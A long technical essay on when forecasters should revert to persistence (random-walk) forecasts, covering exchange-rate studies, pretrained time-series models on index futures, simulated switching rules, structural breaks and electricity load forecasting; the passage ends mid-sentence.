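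Studies disagree partly because they estimate their models on different amounts of past data. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies that used from 42 quarterly to 216 monthly observations. A researcher who tries several lengths and reports the best will find skill too often, while one who tries a single arbitrary length may miss skill that exists. Rossi and Inoue's tests cover a range of lengths and adjust the significance threshold to allow for the search. With these tests, the evidence in favour of economic models became stronger, and in several cases the improvements over persistence came from short estimation windows. These results are some of the better evidence for predictability, and they suggest that the relationships in the models change over time.

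Other economists are more optimistic about longer horizons. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, improved forecasts by estimating one model on many countries together and by forecasting further ahead. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model now fits the dollar's movements against other major currencies well, after fitting poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They credit better monetary policy, especially inflation targeting. But the model fits each movement using variables from the same period, which a forecaster would have to predict first.

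Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, object that persistence beats other methods only when accuracy is measured by the size of the errors. Persistence forecasts no change, so it gives no direction, and a trader could profit from a method that often gets the direction right but the size of the change wrong. The objection matters less to someone who needs the most accurate number, which is the purpose of a fallback rule.

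### Pretrained models on index futures

Pretrained forecasting models are neural networks trained on large collections of time series so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. They do well on broad public benchmarks. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five of them (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 index futures. Each model received the last 400 one-minute observations and forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes.

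The models were tested on four versions of the input: raw prices, one-minute returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and a series in which each step covered a fixed volume of trading instead of a minute. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations. If 160 methods with no skill each had a 2.5% chance of passing a test, about four would be expected to pass.

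Upadhyay guarded against this by writing the analysis plan before looking at the results. The plan reserved data from January 2025 to spring 2026 for a single final test, and Upadhyay opened the data on November 4, 2026. Each model was scored by the ratio of its mean absolute error to that of persistence. A model won only if it reduced the error by at least 0.5% and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was entirely below 1. The plan existed only in Upadhyay's own time-stamped records, and the software had printed summary statistics for the reserved data, such as average returns, before the plan was final. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a negative result.

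None of the 160 combinations beat persistence, and every confidence interval lay above 1. The lowest ratio was about 1.007, for Chronos-2 forecasting the S&P 500 five minutes ahead from returns. With raw prices, the ratios ran from 1.019 to 1.145. The volume-based input was worst, with one ratio of 139, partly because the models had to forecast hundreds of steps beyond their usual range. In a second test on 39 trading days in September and October 2026, after every model had been released, none of the 120 combinations beat persistence.

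The size of the forecasts accounts for much of the error. Suppose the price changes by $\mu$ on average, plus an unpredictable shock with mean zero, and a method forecasts a change of $g$. Under squared error, the expected loss differential is

$$(g-\mu)^2 - \mu^2 = g(g - 2\mu)$$

The method beats persistence only if the expected change $\mu$ has the same sign as the forecast change $g$ and is more than half its size. A forecast of a 10-point rise therefore helps only if the expected rise is more than 5 points. Even a method that tends to predict the right direction will lose to persistence if the changes it forecasts are too large.

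Kronos, which its developers trained on more than 12 billion financial records, is an extreme case. On 2023–24 data, its forecasts varied about 1.5 times as much as the actual price moves, and its error on Nasdaq futures was 1.72 times that of persistence. Upadhyay then rescaled the five other models' forecasts to fit the actual outcomes as closely as possible. Even with this hindsight, their errors were between 0.9965 and 1.002 times that of persistence, short of the required 0.5% improvement. The rescaling helped mainly by moving the forecasts closer to persistence.

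### How the models appeared skilful

The same forecasts looked good on several common measures. The correlation between forecast and actual prices was at least 0.9996 for every model. Persistence scored higher, for the reason Sitaula and Opitz illustrated in their S&P 500 study.

A less familiar measure is the correlation between the ranking of one day's forecasts and the ranking of the price changes that followed. At 30 minutes, Kronos scored 0.188 on this measure, while a trivial rule that always forecasts a return to the average price of the last 400 minutes scored 0.348. At 120 minutes, the rule scored 0.604. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, Kronos and the rule both scored slightly below zero.

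A day with only two forecasts shows where the high score comes from. Suppose the price follows a random walk and a rule forecasts a lower change whenever the price is higher. If the price rises between the two forecasts, the second forecast is lower than the first. The first outcome is that rise, while the second is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, so the first is larger on three out of four such days. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the price falls, so the rule ranks the two changes correctly on 75% of days despite having no predictive ability. The second forecast already reflects the change that the first was supposed to predict, so comparing the two gives the rule credit for information that came too late for the first forecast.

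To check how much of the score on real data came from this effect, Upadhyay randomized the sign of every one-minute return, which removes any predictable direction but keeps the pattern of calm and volatile periods. The trivial rule still scored 0.331 and 0.577, about 95% of its original scores.

A weighted average of recent squared returns forecast volatility (the size of price moves rather than their direction) about 1.5% better than Moirai did. Moirai's input already used this average, because the returns were divided by recent volatility. Moirai still met the criterion in the plan, with 2 to 3% lower error at five minutes than HAR, a standard volatility model based on past averages.

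A negative result is informative only if the test could have found skill. Upadhyay checked this with artificial data in which each one-minute return repeated the direction of the previous one more often than chance. When the direction repeated 70% of the time, a forecaster who knew the pattern passed the test of skill at five minutes in 10 of 11 simulated Nasdaq samples. A linear regression passed in 9, while Chronos-2 and TiRex passed in none. Below about 60%, even the forecaster who knew the pattern rarely passed, so the test cannot rule out a weak signal. It cannot rule out a profitable one either, because in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations the upper limit of the estimated gain per trade was above the cost of trading.

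Upadhyay describes other studies from 2026 that reached similar conclusions in other markets. Konat and Sarwas tried four pretrained models on 19 currencies and bond-market instruments, and none beat a random walk. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin found small, scattered gains on five American shares. Zhong and colleagues found that pretrained models did not beat simple benchmarks at forecasting volatility for 5,000 Chinese shares. Wan and colleagues found that the models' forecasts of hourly share returns were often nearly flat. They treat this as a failure because flat forecasts are no use for ranking shares, but an accurate forecast of a nearly unpredictable return would also be nearly flat.

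### Choosing a model with hindsight and in advance

If several methods each do well at times, a forecaster might do better by switching among them. Sarno and Valente tested this idea on five exchange rates against the dollar: the yen, the pound, the Canadian dollar, the Swiss franc and the mark. They had six predictors, including the gap in interest rates, trade balances and the previous change in the exchange rate. Including or omitting each predictor and a constant gives $2^7 = 128$ possible models. Each quarter, they estimated all 128 using only data published by then, and forecast the next quarter's change.

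They first chose the best model with hindsight, taking for each quarter the one whose forecast turned out closest to the actual change. Then they used nine standard selection rules that a forecaster could have applied at the time. Their benchmark was persistence plus the average past change. Root mean squared errors, approximately in percent, for the three currencies that they tested both ways were:

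| Currency | Best model with hindsight | Nine rules applied in advance | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen | 3.9 | 6.5–7.1 | 6.5 |
| Pound | 3.2 | 5.6–6.1 | 5.1 |
| Swiss franc | 4.8 | 6.8–7.3 | 6.8 |

With hindsight, the error could be cut by 29 to 40%, but none of the nine rules beat the persistence forecast. Under absolute error, six of the rules beat it for the yen by up to 6%, a statistically significant improvement. All nine did worse than it for the pound.

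Much of the hindsight gain would appear even with useless models. Sarno and Valente give an example from the econometrician Ken West, in which someone predicts the toss of a fair coin by tossing two other coins. At least one of the two matches the first coin 75% of the time, so choosing the right predictor afterwards succeeds that often, although nobody can do better than 50% in advance. With seven coins, the hindsight rate would be above 99%.

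To allow for this, Sarno and Valente used a test that measures how well the best of many models would do by luck alone. For the mark, hindsight had lowered the error by 38%, from 6.4% to 4.0%, but under the test that gain could easily be luck. The gain for the Canadian dollar was also consistent with luck. For the yen, the pound and, less clearly, the franc, the test indicated that the predictors contained some information.

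Sarno and Valente conclude that the selection rules were at fault. With hindsight, the best model changed often, and a predictor typically stayed in it for about two quarters. The rules for choosing a model in advance kept the same predictors for years. But the best model would also change often if its success were mostly luck, so frequent changes are weak evidence of a shifting economy. Sarno and Valente did find that the changes were not fully random, so a better rule might predict some of them.

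Adapting faster to recent data did not help. One of the nine rules chose the model with the smallest error in the latest quarter, much like a trailing window of one period. Its root mean squared error was 7 to 20% above the benchmark's, the highest of the nine for the pound and the franc and tied for the highest for the yen. Sarno and Valente also estimated the models on only the latest five years of data to let them adapt faster. For the yen, this lowered the hindsight error but raised the mean absolute errors of the nine rules to between 15 and 28% above the benchmark's. If a predictor is useful for two quarters, the forecaster must wait through the first to see that it works and can use it only in the second.

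The pool also included persistence, so each rule could have selected it, but most never did. The exception was a rule that penalises extra predictors heavily, which selected persistence, with or without the average change, about 63% of the time. Its mean absolute error for the pound was nearly the same as the benchmark's, but for the yen it was among the highest of the nine.

### The cost of leaving persistence

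These results suggest that on a traded price the forecaster should start from persistence and leave it only on strong evidence. To see how much evidence a short record provides, take a method with no skill that forecasts a change of size $g$ each period, up or down, while the actual change is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected loss differential is $g^2$, by the formula above with $\mu = 0$, so every departure from persistence costs $g^2$ on average. Over $m$ periods, the average loss differential varies around $g^2$ with a standard deviation of $2g\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The probability that the method nevertheless beats persistence over the window is

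$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{m}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For forecasts a fifth as large as a typical change ($g = 0.2\sigma$), this gives:

| Window (periods) | Chance that a method without skill looks better |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 60 | 22% |
| 250 | 6% |

A fallback rule with a 20-period window would therefore keep this method in use about a third of the time. Always using the method raises the squared error by 4%. The rule reduces this increase to about 1.3%, but always using persistence would avoid it altogether. Smaller departures add less error but take longer to detect. With $g = 0.1\sigma$, the method still looks better than persistence over 250 periods about 21% of the time. If the forecaster watches five unrelated methods with $g = 0.2\sigma$, the chance that at least one looks better than persistence over 20 periods is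 about 86%.

Kronos's daily forecasts for Nasdaq futures looked promising in Upadhyay's test. In 2023–24, they had a rank correlation of 0.133 with the next day's returns. Upadhyay put this signal in the plan before opening the reserved data, where the correlation was 0.116 over 349 days, with about a 1.5% probability of a score that high by chance. Yet trading on the forecasts earned $4,682, while holding the contract throughout earned $13,587. Over the next 119 days the correlation was −0.008. A correlation measured over 119 days can easily be off by 0.09 in either direction, so these are too few days to show whether the signal disappeared or never existed.

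## A simulated series that shows what switching costs

In a simulated series, we know the true expected loss differential, so we can check whether a particular switch to persistence was right. We can't do this for a traded price. Suppose a method alternates between good spells, when it beats persistence, and bad spells, when it does worse. The loss differential averages −0.2 per period in good spells and +0.6 in bad ones. It is normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, independently across periods. The forecaster sees the loss differentials but not which spell the method is in, and applies the simplest fallback rule, using persistence whenever the mean loss differential over the last $m$ periods is above zero.

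The losses in a single period are weak evidence of whether a spell is good or bad, because persistence has the smaller loss in 42% of the periods of a good spell and the method has the smaller loss in 27% of the periods of a bad one.

The series favours switching in one respect, because the expected loss differential between the two forecasts changes sign by construction. Zhu and Timmermann (2021), in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, point out that switching can help only if this happens, since otherwise one forecast dominates. A forecaster with real data cannot be sure that it will.

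### False switches and delays

In a good spell the window mean has an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The chance that it is above zero anyway, so that the rule makes a false switch, is

$$P(\bar{d}_t > 0) = \Phi(-0.2\sqrt{m})$$

With a 10-period window, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.32, larger than the advantage of 0.2 that the rule has to detect, and the rule has a 26% chance of choosing the wrong forecast in a good period. That chance falls to 8% with 50 periods and 2% with 100. Wrong choices come in runs because successive windows share all but one of their periods. With a 10-period window, the rule makes about 11 false switches in 200 good periods, and each lasts 4.5 periods on average.

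When a bad spell starts, the window still consists mostly of good periods. After $k$ bad periods the expected window mean is above zero if

$$\frac{0.6k - 0.2(m-k)}{m} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k > \frac{0.2}{0.8}\,m$$

so the rule typically needs bad periods to fill a quarter of the window. The delay in switching back follows from the same condition. Once the bad spell is over, the mean stays positive until fewer than a quarter of the periods in the window are bad, which takes $0.75m$ good periods. This holds for any bad spell longer than a quarter of the window. A shorter one never pulls the expected mean above zero.

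| Window | Chance of a false switch | Delay after a bad spell starts | Delay after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 25 | 75 |

The rule takes three times as long to leave persistence as to adopt it, because a bad period moves the mean three times as far from zero as a good one. But both delays add the same total loss, $0.15m$, since late adoption loses 0.6 per period for $0.25m$ periods and late return loses 0.2 per period for $0.75m$ periods.

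### Adding up a full cycle

Take a cycle of 200 good periods and $B$ bad ones, and measure the total saving against always using the method. Let $p$ be the chance of a false switch. If $B$ is more than a quarter of the window, the net gain is

$$0.6\left(B - 0.25m\right) - 0.2\,(0.75m) - 0.2\,p\,(200 - 0.75m)$$

The terms are the saving during the bad spell, the loss from returning late, and the loss from false switches in the rest of the good spell. This treats each transition as if it happened exactly on schedule. In fact the window mean is close to zero around a transition, so noise makes the rule change early or late. To allow for that, note that when the window contains $k$ bad periods, the chance that the rule is using persistence is

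$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.8k - 0.2m}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

The exact expected gain in the last column is this chance times the next period's average loss differential, summed over the cycle.

| Bad periods | Window | Saved in bad spell | Lost returning late | Lost to false switches | Net gain | Net gain with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | +10.9 | +9.9 |
| 40 | 50 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.6 | +6.4 | +6.1 |
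| 40 | 100 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 0.6 | −6.6 | −5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | −7.1 | −7.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | −3.1 | −4.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −2.3 |

A forecaster who always knew whether the current spell was good or bad would gain 24 in the cycle with 40 bad periods. The 10-period window gains less than half of that, mainly because of false switches. The 100-period window almost never switches falsely, but it uses persistence for only 15 of the 40 bad periods and then for 75 good ones. The net gain peaks at about 11.2 with a window of 16 periods and is at least 10.7 for every window from 10 to 25.

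With 10 bad periods, perfect knowledge would be worth only 6, and the short window loses more than that to false switches. The longer windows barely respond to the bad spell, but it still does damage afterwards. Ten bad periods inside a 50-period window raise the chance of using persistence from 8% to 39% for the first 41 periods after the method has recovered. This is why including the noise makes those rows worse.

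The bad spell must last about 22 periods for the 10-period window to break even, 29 for the 50-period window and 51 for the 100-period window. A forecaster who chooses $m$ is therefore guessing how long bad spells last, and few records contain enough of them to estimate their typical length.

### The fastest possible detection

The CUSUM, which statisticians often use to detect changes in data as they arrive, is a better detector than a trailing mean. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. On the simulated series, each loss differential $d$ adds $0.8(d - 0.2)$ to the total. This amount is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of $d$ in a bad spell and its likelihood in a good one. The forecaster raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

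The threshold creates the same trade-off as the window. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with 500 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, after which the mean rises to 0.1. A threshold of 2 detected the change 60 periods late. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it gave a false alarm at period 112.

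They also give a lower bound on the average delay of any detector. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ per period, the delay is at least about $|\log \alpha|/D$, where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. Here $D = 0.8^2/2 = 0.32$. If the forecaster accepts one false alarm per 200 periods, the bound is about 17 periods, and for one per 1,000 it is about 22. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for very rare false alarms. Even so, a 10-period bad spell will usually be over before any detector with so few false alarms can find it. The 10-period window reacts in 2.5 periods because it gives a false alarm about every 17 periods.

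*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T.L. Lai's work, describes a CUSUM limited to a window of recent periods. Lai's threshold is $\log(2m/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is now the accepted chance of a false alarm within any stretch of $m$ periods. For 50 periods and a 5% chance, the threshold is 7.6. Each bad period adds 0.32 to the total on average, so an alarm takes roughly 24 periods.

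Most of this theory assumes that a change is permanent. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, study changes that start and later end, as bad spells do, and argue that in some uses a detection after a deadline should count as a miss. In the cycle with 10 bad periods, the 50-period window is most likely to be using persistence just after the last bad period, when persistence can only make the forecasts worse. Sokolov and colleagues would choose the rule with the highest chance of detecting a change within a set time, for a given chance of a false alarm over a short stretch.

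### Evidence from forecasting after a break

Economists have tested similar rules for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relationships that a model describes. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tried a strategy in which the forecaster keeps a running total of the model's errors, with limits wide enough to allow for repeated testing. When the total crosses a limit, the forecaster assumes that a break has just occurred, waits for enough new data to re-estimate the model, and then gradually shifts weight from the old model to one that uses only the new data.

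In the simulations, a simple model forecasts one period ahead from the latest value. Forecasting starts at period 100, and at period 110 the model's constant term changes from 0 to a new level. The table gives the root mean squared error up to period 150, relative to that of a model that uses all past data and ignores the break.

| Strategy | No break | Constant moves to 0.4 | To 0.8 | To 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
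| Detect the break, then shift weight over 20 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Always use the last 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Always use the last 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average the forecasts from all possible windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Waiting for an alarm was safe but gained little. The 20-period window gained the most after a large break but did 9% worse when nothing had changed. Averaging over all windows did only 1% worse in that case, achieved much of the gain after a break, and didn't require deciding whether a break had happened.

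Eklund and colleagues then applied the strategies to 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. Tests on the full British data found breaks in 33 series. On the British series, detection lowered the error by 2 to 3% on average, and averaging over windows lowered it by 8 to 10%. Only 6 American series had detectable breaks. Averaging raised the American error by 3% in the first test period and lowered it by 1% and 5% in the next two, while detection changed it by about 1% or less in all three. Detection also did the least harm when it failed. In the British data for 1992 to 1999, its worst error on any series was 5% above the full-data model's, compared with 27% for averaging and 53% for a 40-period window.

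These strategies change the data behind a model and do not replace the model with persistence. The econometrician David Hendry has often recommended forecasting with a random walk after a break. Eklund and colleagues mention the idea and set it aside. Their 2011 working paper, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, nevertheless contains a formula that covers it. Suppose a series is a level plus noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and that in each period the level shifts with probability $p$ by an amount with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The expected squared error of a forecast that averages the last $m$ values is

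$$\left(\frac{(m-1)(2m-1)}{6m}+1\right)p\,\sigma_u^2 + \frac{m+1}{m}\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The first part grows with $m$ because older values come from older levels, and the second shrinks because averaging removes noise. With $m=1$ the forecast is persistence. If the level shifts once in 20 periods, with a shift variance one third of the noise variance, the best window is about 13 periods and its squared error is $1.16\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Averaging 100 periods gives $1.57\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and persistence gives $2.02\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Persistence beats even a two-period average only when $p\sigma_u^2$ is more than twice $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A forecaster who falls back to persistence on a noisy series with occasional shifts therefore drops an outdated level but takes on the full noise of one observation.

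*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports the related result that random-walk forecasts raise the squared error when there is no break or an unpredictable one, and lower it when the break is predictable.

### Refining the rule

Most proposals for improving the fallback rule try to reduce false switches without adding much delay. The table shows each one applied separately to the 10-period window, with the noise included.

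| Rule | Net gain with 40 bad periods | Net gain with 10 bad periods |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | +9.9 | −7.5 |
| More weight on recent errors | +10.2 | −7.1 |
| Margin of 0.2 before switching | +13.9 | −2.2 |
| Choice reviewed every 20 periods | +4.6 | −10.1 |
| 5% significance test before switching | +11.0 | +0.2 |
| Half-and-half blend in place of persistence | +9.6 | −0.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of the spells | +24.0 | +6.0 |

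Recency weights that shrink by about 18% with each step into the past produce as much noise as a 10-period window, so the chance of a false switch is the same. The delay at the start of a bad spell falls from 2.5 periods to 1.4, but this reduces the loss by only about 0.3 to 0.5 per cycle, because false switches were the main source of loss with such a short window.

With a margin of 0.2, the rule uses persistence only while the window mean is above 0.2. The chance of a false switch drops from 26% to 10%. Switching to persistence takes 5 periods instead of 2.5, but switching back takes 5 instead of 7.5. The margin is midway between the two spells' averages, and the CUSUM subtracts the same amount from each loss differential. With a 50-period window, which already makes few false switches, the same margin lowers the gain from 6.1 to 3.7. Choosing the margin well also requires knowing how the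 method performs in good and bad spells.

Work on structural breaks supports ignoring small changes. Suppose a series has shifted to a new mean, with $n_1$ observations before the shift and $n_2$ after it. Averaging only the later observations beats averaging all of them if the shift is larger than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

which is the standard error of its own estimate. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, showed that the threshold is higher when the forecaster must also estimate when the break happened. It is about 1.2 standard errors for a break late in the sample and 3 for an early one. In a large collection of American economic and financial series, their test found breaks worth acting on two to three times less often than a standard test for breaks would suggest.

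One way to impose a minimum stay is to review the choice only every 20 periods. The rule then still spends 26% of the good spell on persistence, and each transition comes 9.5 periods later on average. Reviewing less often therefore makes the forecasts worse on this series, but it reduces the changes of forecast from about 24 per cycle to about 6. That is worthwhile only if each change adds more than about 0.3 units of loss for the user, for instance because someone has to redo a production plan. A minimum stay that applies only after a switch to persistence would lengthen each false switch from an average of 4.5 periods to at least 20. Eklund and colleagues found no theoretical guide for the length of their own waiting and blending periods, and set them arbitrarily.

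*A statistical test.* A one-sided 5% test requires the window mean to be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, a margin of 0.52 for 10 periods. False switches fall to 1% of good periods, but even when the whole window is bad, the rule uses persistence only 60% of the time. The test is the only refinement in the table that avoids a loss when bad spells are short. When they are long, it gains less than the smaller margin, and with a 50-period window it cuts the gain from 6.1 to 3.0.

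Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, tested this kind of caution in simulations with up to 200 observations. They compared the forecasts of a simpler and a more complex model over the second half of each sample, then used one of two rules to forecast the next value. The first rule chose the more accurate model, and the second chose the simpler model unless the complex one was significantly more accurate at the 5% level. Adding the test did not systematically improve accuracy. A plain comparison already behaved like a test at roughly the 20% level, and the 5% test often kept the simpler model when the complex one was better. The test helped when the simpler model was correct or nearly so, especially in small samples. The processes in their main simulations did not change over time, so the results apply to choosing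 a model once, not to returning to it later.

A test's result also depends on the period of data used. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, compared two standard models' forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's share returns. The Diebold–Mariano test favoured one model, the other or neither, depending on the date at which the evaluation started. They describe a related 2010 test by Giacomini and Rossi, which uses the mean loss differential over rolling windows to check whether two models' relative accuracy has changed. Giacomini and Rossi left largely open what a forecaster should do after finding a change.

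Unlike a fixed margin, a test adapts to the size of the noise. If the standard deviation of the loss differential doubled during a good spell, the plain 10-period rule would switch falsely 38% of the time, even though the method's average advantage had not changed. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) makes a similar point about tests that track only a model's own losses. Those losses also rise when shocks become larger, so a detected failure is not by itself a reason to abandon the model. Comparing the model with persistence removes part of this problem, since large shocks hurt both forecasts.

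*A blend.* Instead of replacing the method, the rule can average it with persistence. Let $f_M$ and $f_P$ be the two forecasts, and $L_M$ and $L_P$ their squared errors. The squared error of the half-and-half blend is exactly

$$\frac{L_M + L_P}{2} - \frac{(f_M - f_P)^2}{4}$$

The blend therefore gets half of persistence's advantage or disadvantage, plus a reduction in squared error that grows with the distance between the forecasts. The blend row assumes that the squared distance averages 0.2, which makes this reduction 0.05. A false switch then raises squared error by 0.05 per period instead of 0.2, and a correct one lowers it by 0.35 instead of 0.6. The gain with long bad spells is almost the same as for the plain rule, and the loss with short ones nearly disappears.

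If the squared distance averages 0.4, the blend adds no error in good spells and reduces error by 0.4 per period in bad ones. The forecaster should then use it all the time, for a gain of 16 with 40 bad periods and 4 with 10. These gains are larger than those of any switching rule in the table. This result is consistent with Eklund and colleagues' tests, in which averaging over windows did well.

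Boot and Pick combine two forecasts, one from the data after a break and one from all the data. If $W$ is their test statistic for a break, the post-break forecast gets a weight of $W/(1+W)$ and the other gets the rest, so a statistic of 3 puts 75% of the weight on the post-break forecast. The combination beat the post-break forecast alone in a wide range of cases, but for small breaks it was worse than ignoring the break, since partial weighting can still react to noise.

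### Longer horizons

These figures are for one-period-ahead forecasts. At a horizon of $h$ periods, errors become known later, which adds $h-1$ periods to each delay. Suppose the loss differential has the same averages and standard deviation at a horizon of 12. With 40 bad periods and a 10-period window, the rule adopts persistence 13.5 periods into the bad spell and drops it 18.5 periods after the spell ends. If we ignore noise during the transitions, the longer delays alone reduce the net gain from 10.9 to 2.6.

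The second handicap is that the errors overlap. The errors of a forecast made in January for the following January and one made in February for the following February share eleven monthly shocks. On a random walk, errors $j$ periods apart have a correlation of $1 - j/h$. If the loss differentials have the same correlation, a 50-period window at a horizon of 12 contains about as much information as 4.5 independent periods, and a 10-period window about as much as 1.4. Under that assumption, the overlap raises the chance of a false switch from 8% to 34% for the longer window and from 26% to 41% for the shorter one.

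With both handicaps, the 10-period window loses 2.6 per cycle and the 50-period window loses 10, although both gained at a horizon of one period. A significance test that treats the periods as independent would also trigger a switch far too easily. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) argues that tests for a fall in accuracy need a correction when losses depend strongly on losses far in the past. The correction makes false switches rarer, but the rule then needs more evidence, which already arrives 11 periods late at a horizon of 12.

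## Electricity load and weights that follow recent errors

Electricity load, the total power that consumers draw from a grid, suits rules based on recent errors. Operators measure it continuously, so a forecaster learns the error of a day-ahead forecast within about a day. Load usually has strong daily and weekly cycles, so seasonal persistence is the natural benchmark.

Yesterday's load is a poor forecast for a Saturday or a Monday because offices and factories follow the working week. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) takes three versions of seasonal persistence from earlier work on electricity prices. The first repeats the previous day's values, the second repeats those from the same day a week earlier, and the third uses the weekly version for Saturday, Sunday and Monday and the daily version otherwise. The study selects one of them on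 data kept out of the final test, because the apparent gain of a pretrained model depends on which version it is compared with.

Some loads have weak cycles. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the average error of plain persistence was within 1% of that of seasonal persistence at every horizon. The best model, Chronos-2, had an error about 25% lower one day ahead. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) covers a computer cluster whose load has little daily pattern, and seasonal persistence did badly there. Plain persistence had the lowest mean absolute error over the next hour, at 0.738 kilowatts against 0.747 for a neural network, and over the next four hours, at 1.286 against 1.313. The network had a slightly lower error over 24 hours. It was also better at forecasting the range of likely outcomes at all three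 horizons, which matters to an operator planning reserves.

Brauns, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Vertical Power Flow Forecast with LSTMs Using Regular Training Update Strategies*, describe persistence as often hard to beat up to about an hour ahead. They forecast the power flowing through seven German transformers between the medium- and high-voltage grids, which combines local consumption with local wind and solar output. One hour ahead, plain persistence had a smaller error than a neural network trained once. At 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, the network beat plain persistence but had a larger error than a forecast that repeated the previous day's values. At 24 and 48 hours, the two persistence forecasts are identical because the last reading comes from the same time of day as the target, and they also beat the network.

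When Brauns and colleagues retrained the network every day on the previous day's data, it beat both forecasts at every horizon. Their sample favours persistence over the network they trained once, because they chose transformers where an earlier version of the network had performed poorly, mostly after changes such as a new wind farm. Their results may also favour retraining, because they compared eight retraining settings on the test data and kept the best.

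### Falling back on failure and on error

A forecaster may replace a method because it cannot run, or because it runs but has been inaccurate. OpenSTEF, an open-source system for forecasting energy on the grid, handles the two cases differently. According to its *Reliability and Fallback Strategies*, the system checks the inputs before each forecast and by default requires at least half of the values to be present. If fewer are present, or the model fails to load, a backup forecaster repeats the load from seven days earlier, or from 14 days earlier if last week's values are missing.

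This fallback does not depend on comparing past errors, so it cannot make the false switches seen in the simulated series, although a faulty input check can trigger it needlessly. Operators schedule power plants and bid in markets at fixed times, and a missing forecast is often worse than an imperfect one, so the weekly pattern only has to be better than no forecast. The backup also gives less information than the main model. According to OpenSTEF's user guide, it produces only a single value for each time, while most of the other forecasters give a range.

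When a stuck meter has reported the same value for 24 hours, plain persistence repeats the fault. OpenSTEF can forecast zero or a median instead, depending on the settings.

When a model runs but its accuracy falls below a threshold, the example code in the documentation starts retraining and keeps using the last valid forecast instead of switching to the weekly pattern. OpenSTEF also retrains any model more than seven days old and compares the two, penalising the old model's score by a factor of 1.2. If the score were an average error, an old model's error of 5 would count as 6, so a new model with an error of 5.8 would replace it. The documentation's example uses $R^2$, the share of variation that the model explains, for which higher is better. The old score must therefore be divided by 1.2 to favour the new model, so 0.90 would count as 0.75.

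The penalty favours the new model, unlike the margin in the simulated series, which kept the method in use from being replaced because of noise. OpenSTEF applies the penalty because an old model's accuracy will keep falling as consumption changes. A new model can therefore replace the old one even when it did somewhat worse in the comparison.

Choosing a model by its latest error alone has worked less well. Svoboda, Basterrech and colleagues (2023), in *A Natural Gas Consumption Forecasting System for Continual Learning Scenarios*, forecast hourly gas consumption in Prague, and electricity load, a day at a time from 2014 to 2020. They divided the year at dates where consumption had shifted in 2013 and trained a separate group of decision-tree models for each part. One version changed groups on those dates. Two others used the latest errors during the week before and the week after each date,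 one to weight the two neighbouring groups and the other to choose the group with the smaller error. Persistence was not a candidate. The table gives the average percentage errors when the year was divided at the fewest dates.

| Rule | Gas | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|
| One group of models all year | 12.94 | 6.84 |
| Change groups on fixed dates | 12.32 | 6.83 |
| Near each date, weight both groups by latest error | 12.29 | 7.05 |
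| Near each date, use the group with the smaller latest error | 12.48 | 7.10 |

Following the latest error did worse than changing on the fixed dates for both series, and worse than never changing for load. With 13 dates, when the two-week periods could cover half the year, following the latest error raised the error on gas to 14.72%, against 13.09% for fixed dates. This may be partly because both groups also trained on every day in those periods and so became less specialised.

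### Weights that shrink with accumulated loss

Instead of choosing one forecaster, a running-weights rule averages them and adjusts the weights after every period. Take two forecasters, a model and persistence, with accumulated losses $L_M$ and $L_P$. Each weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L}$, so the weight on persistence is

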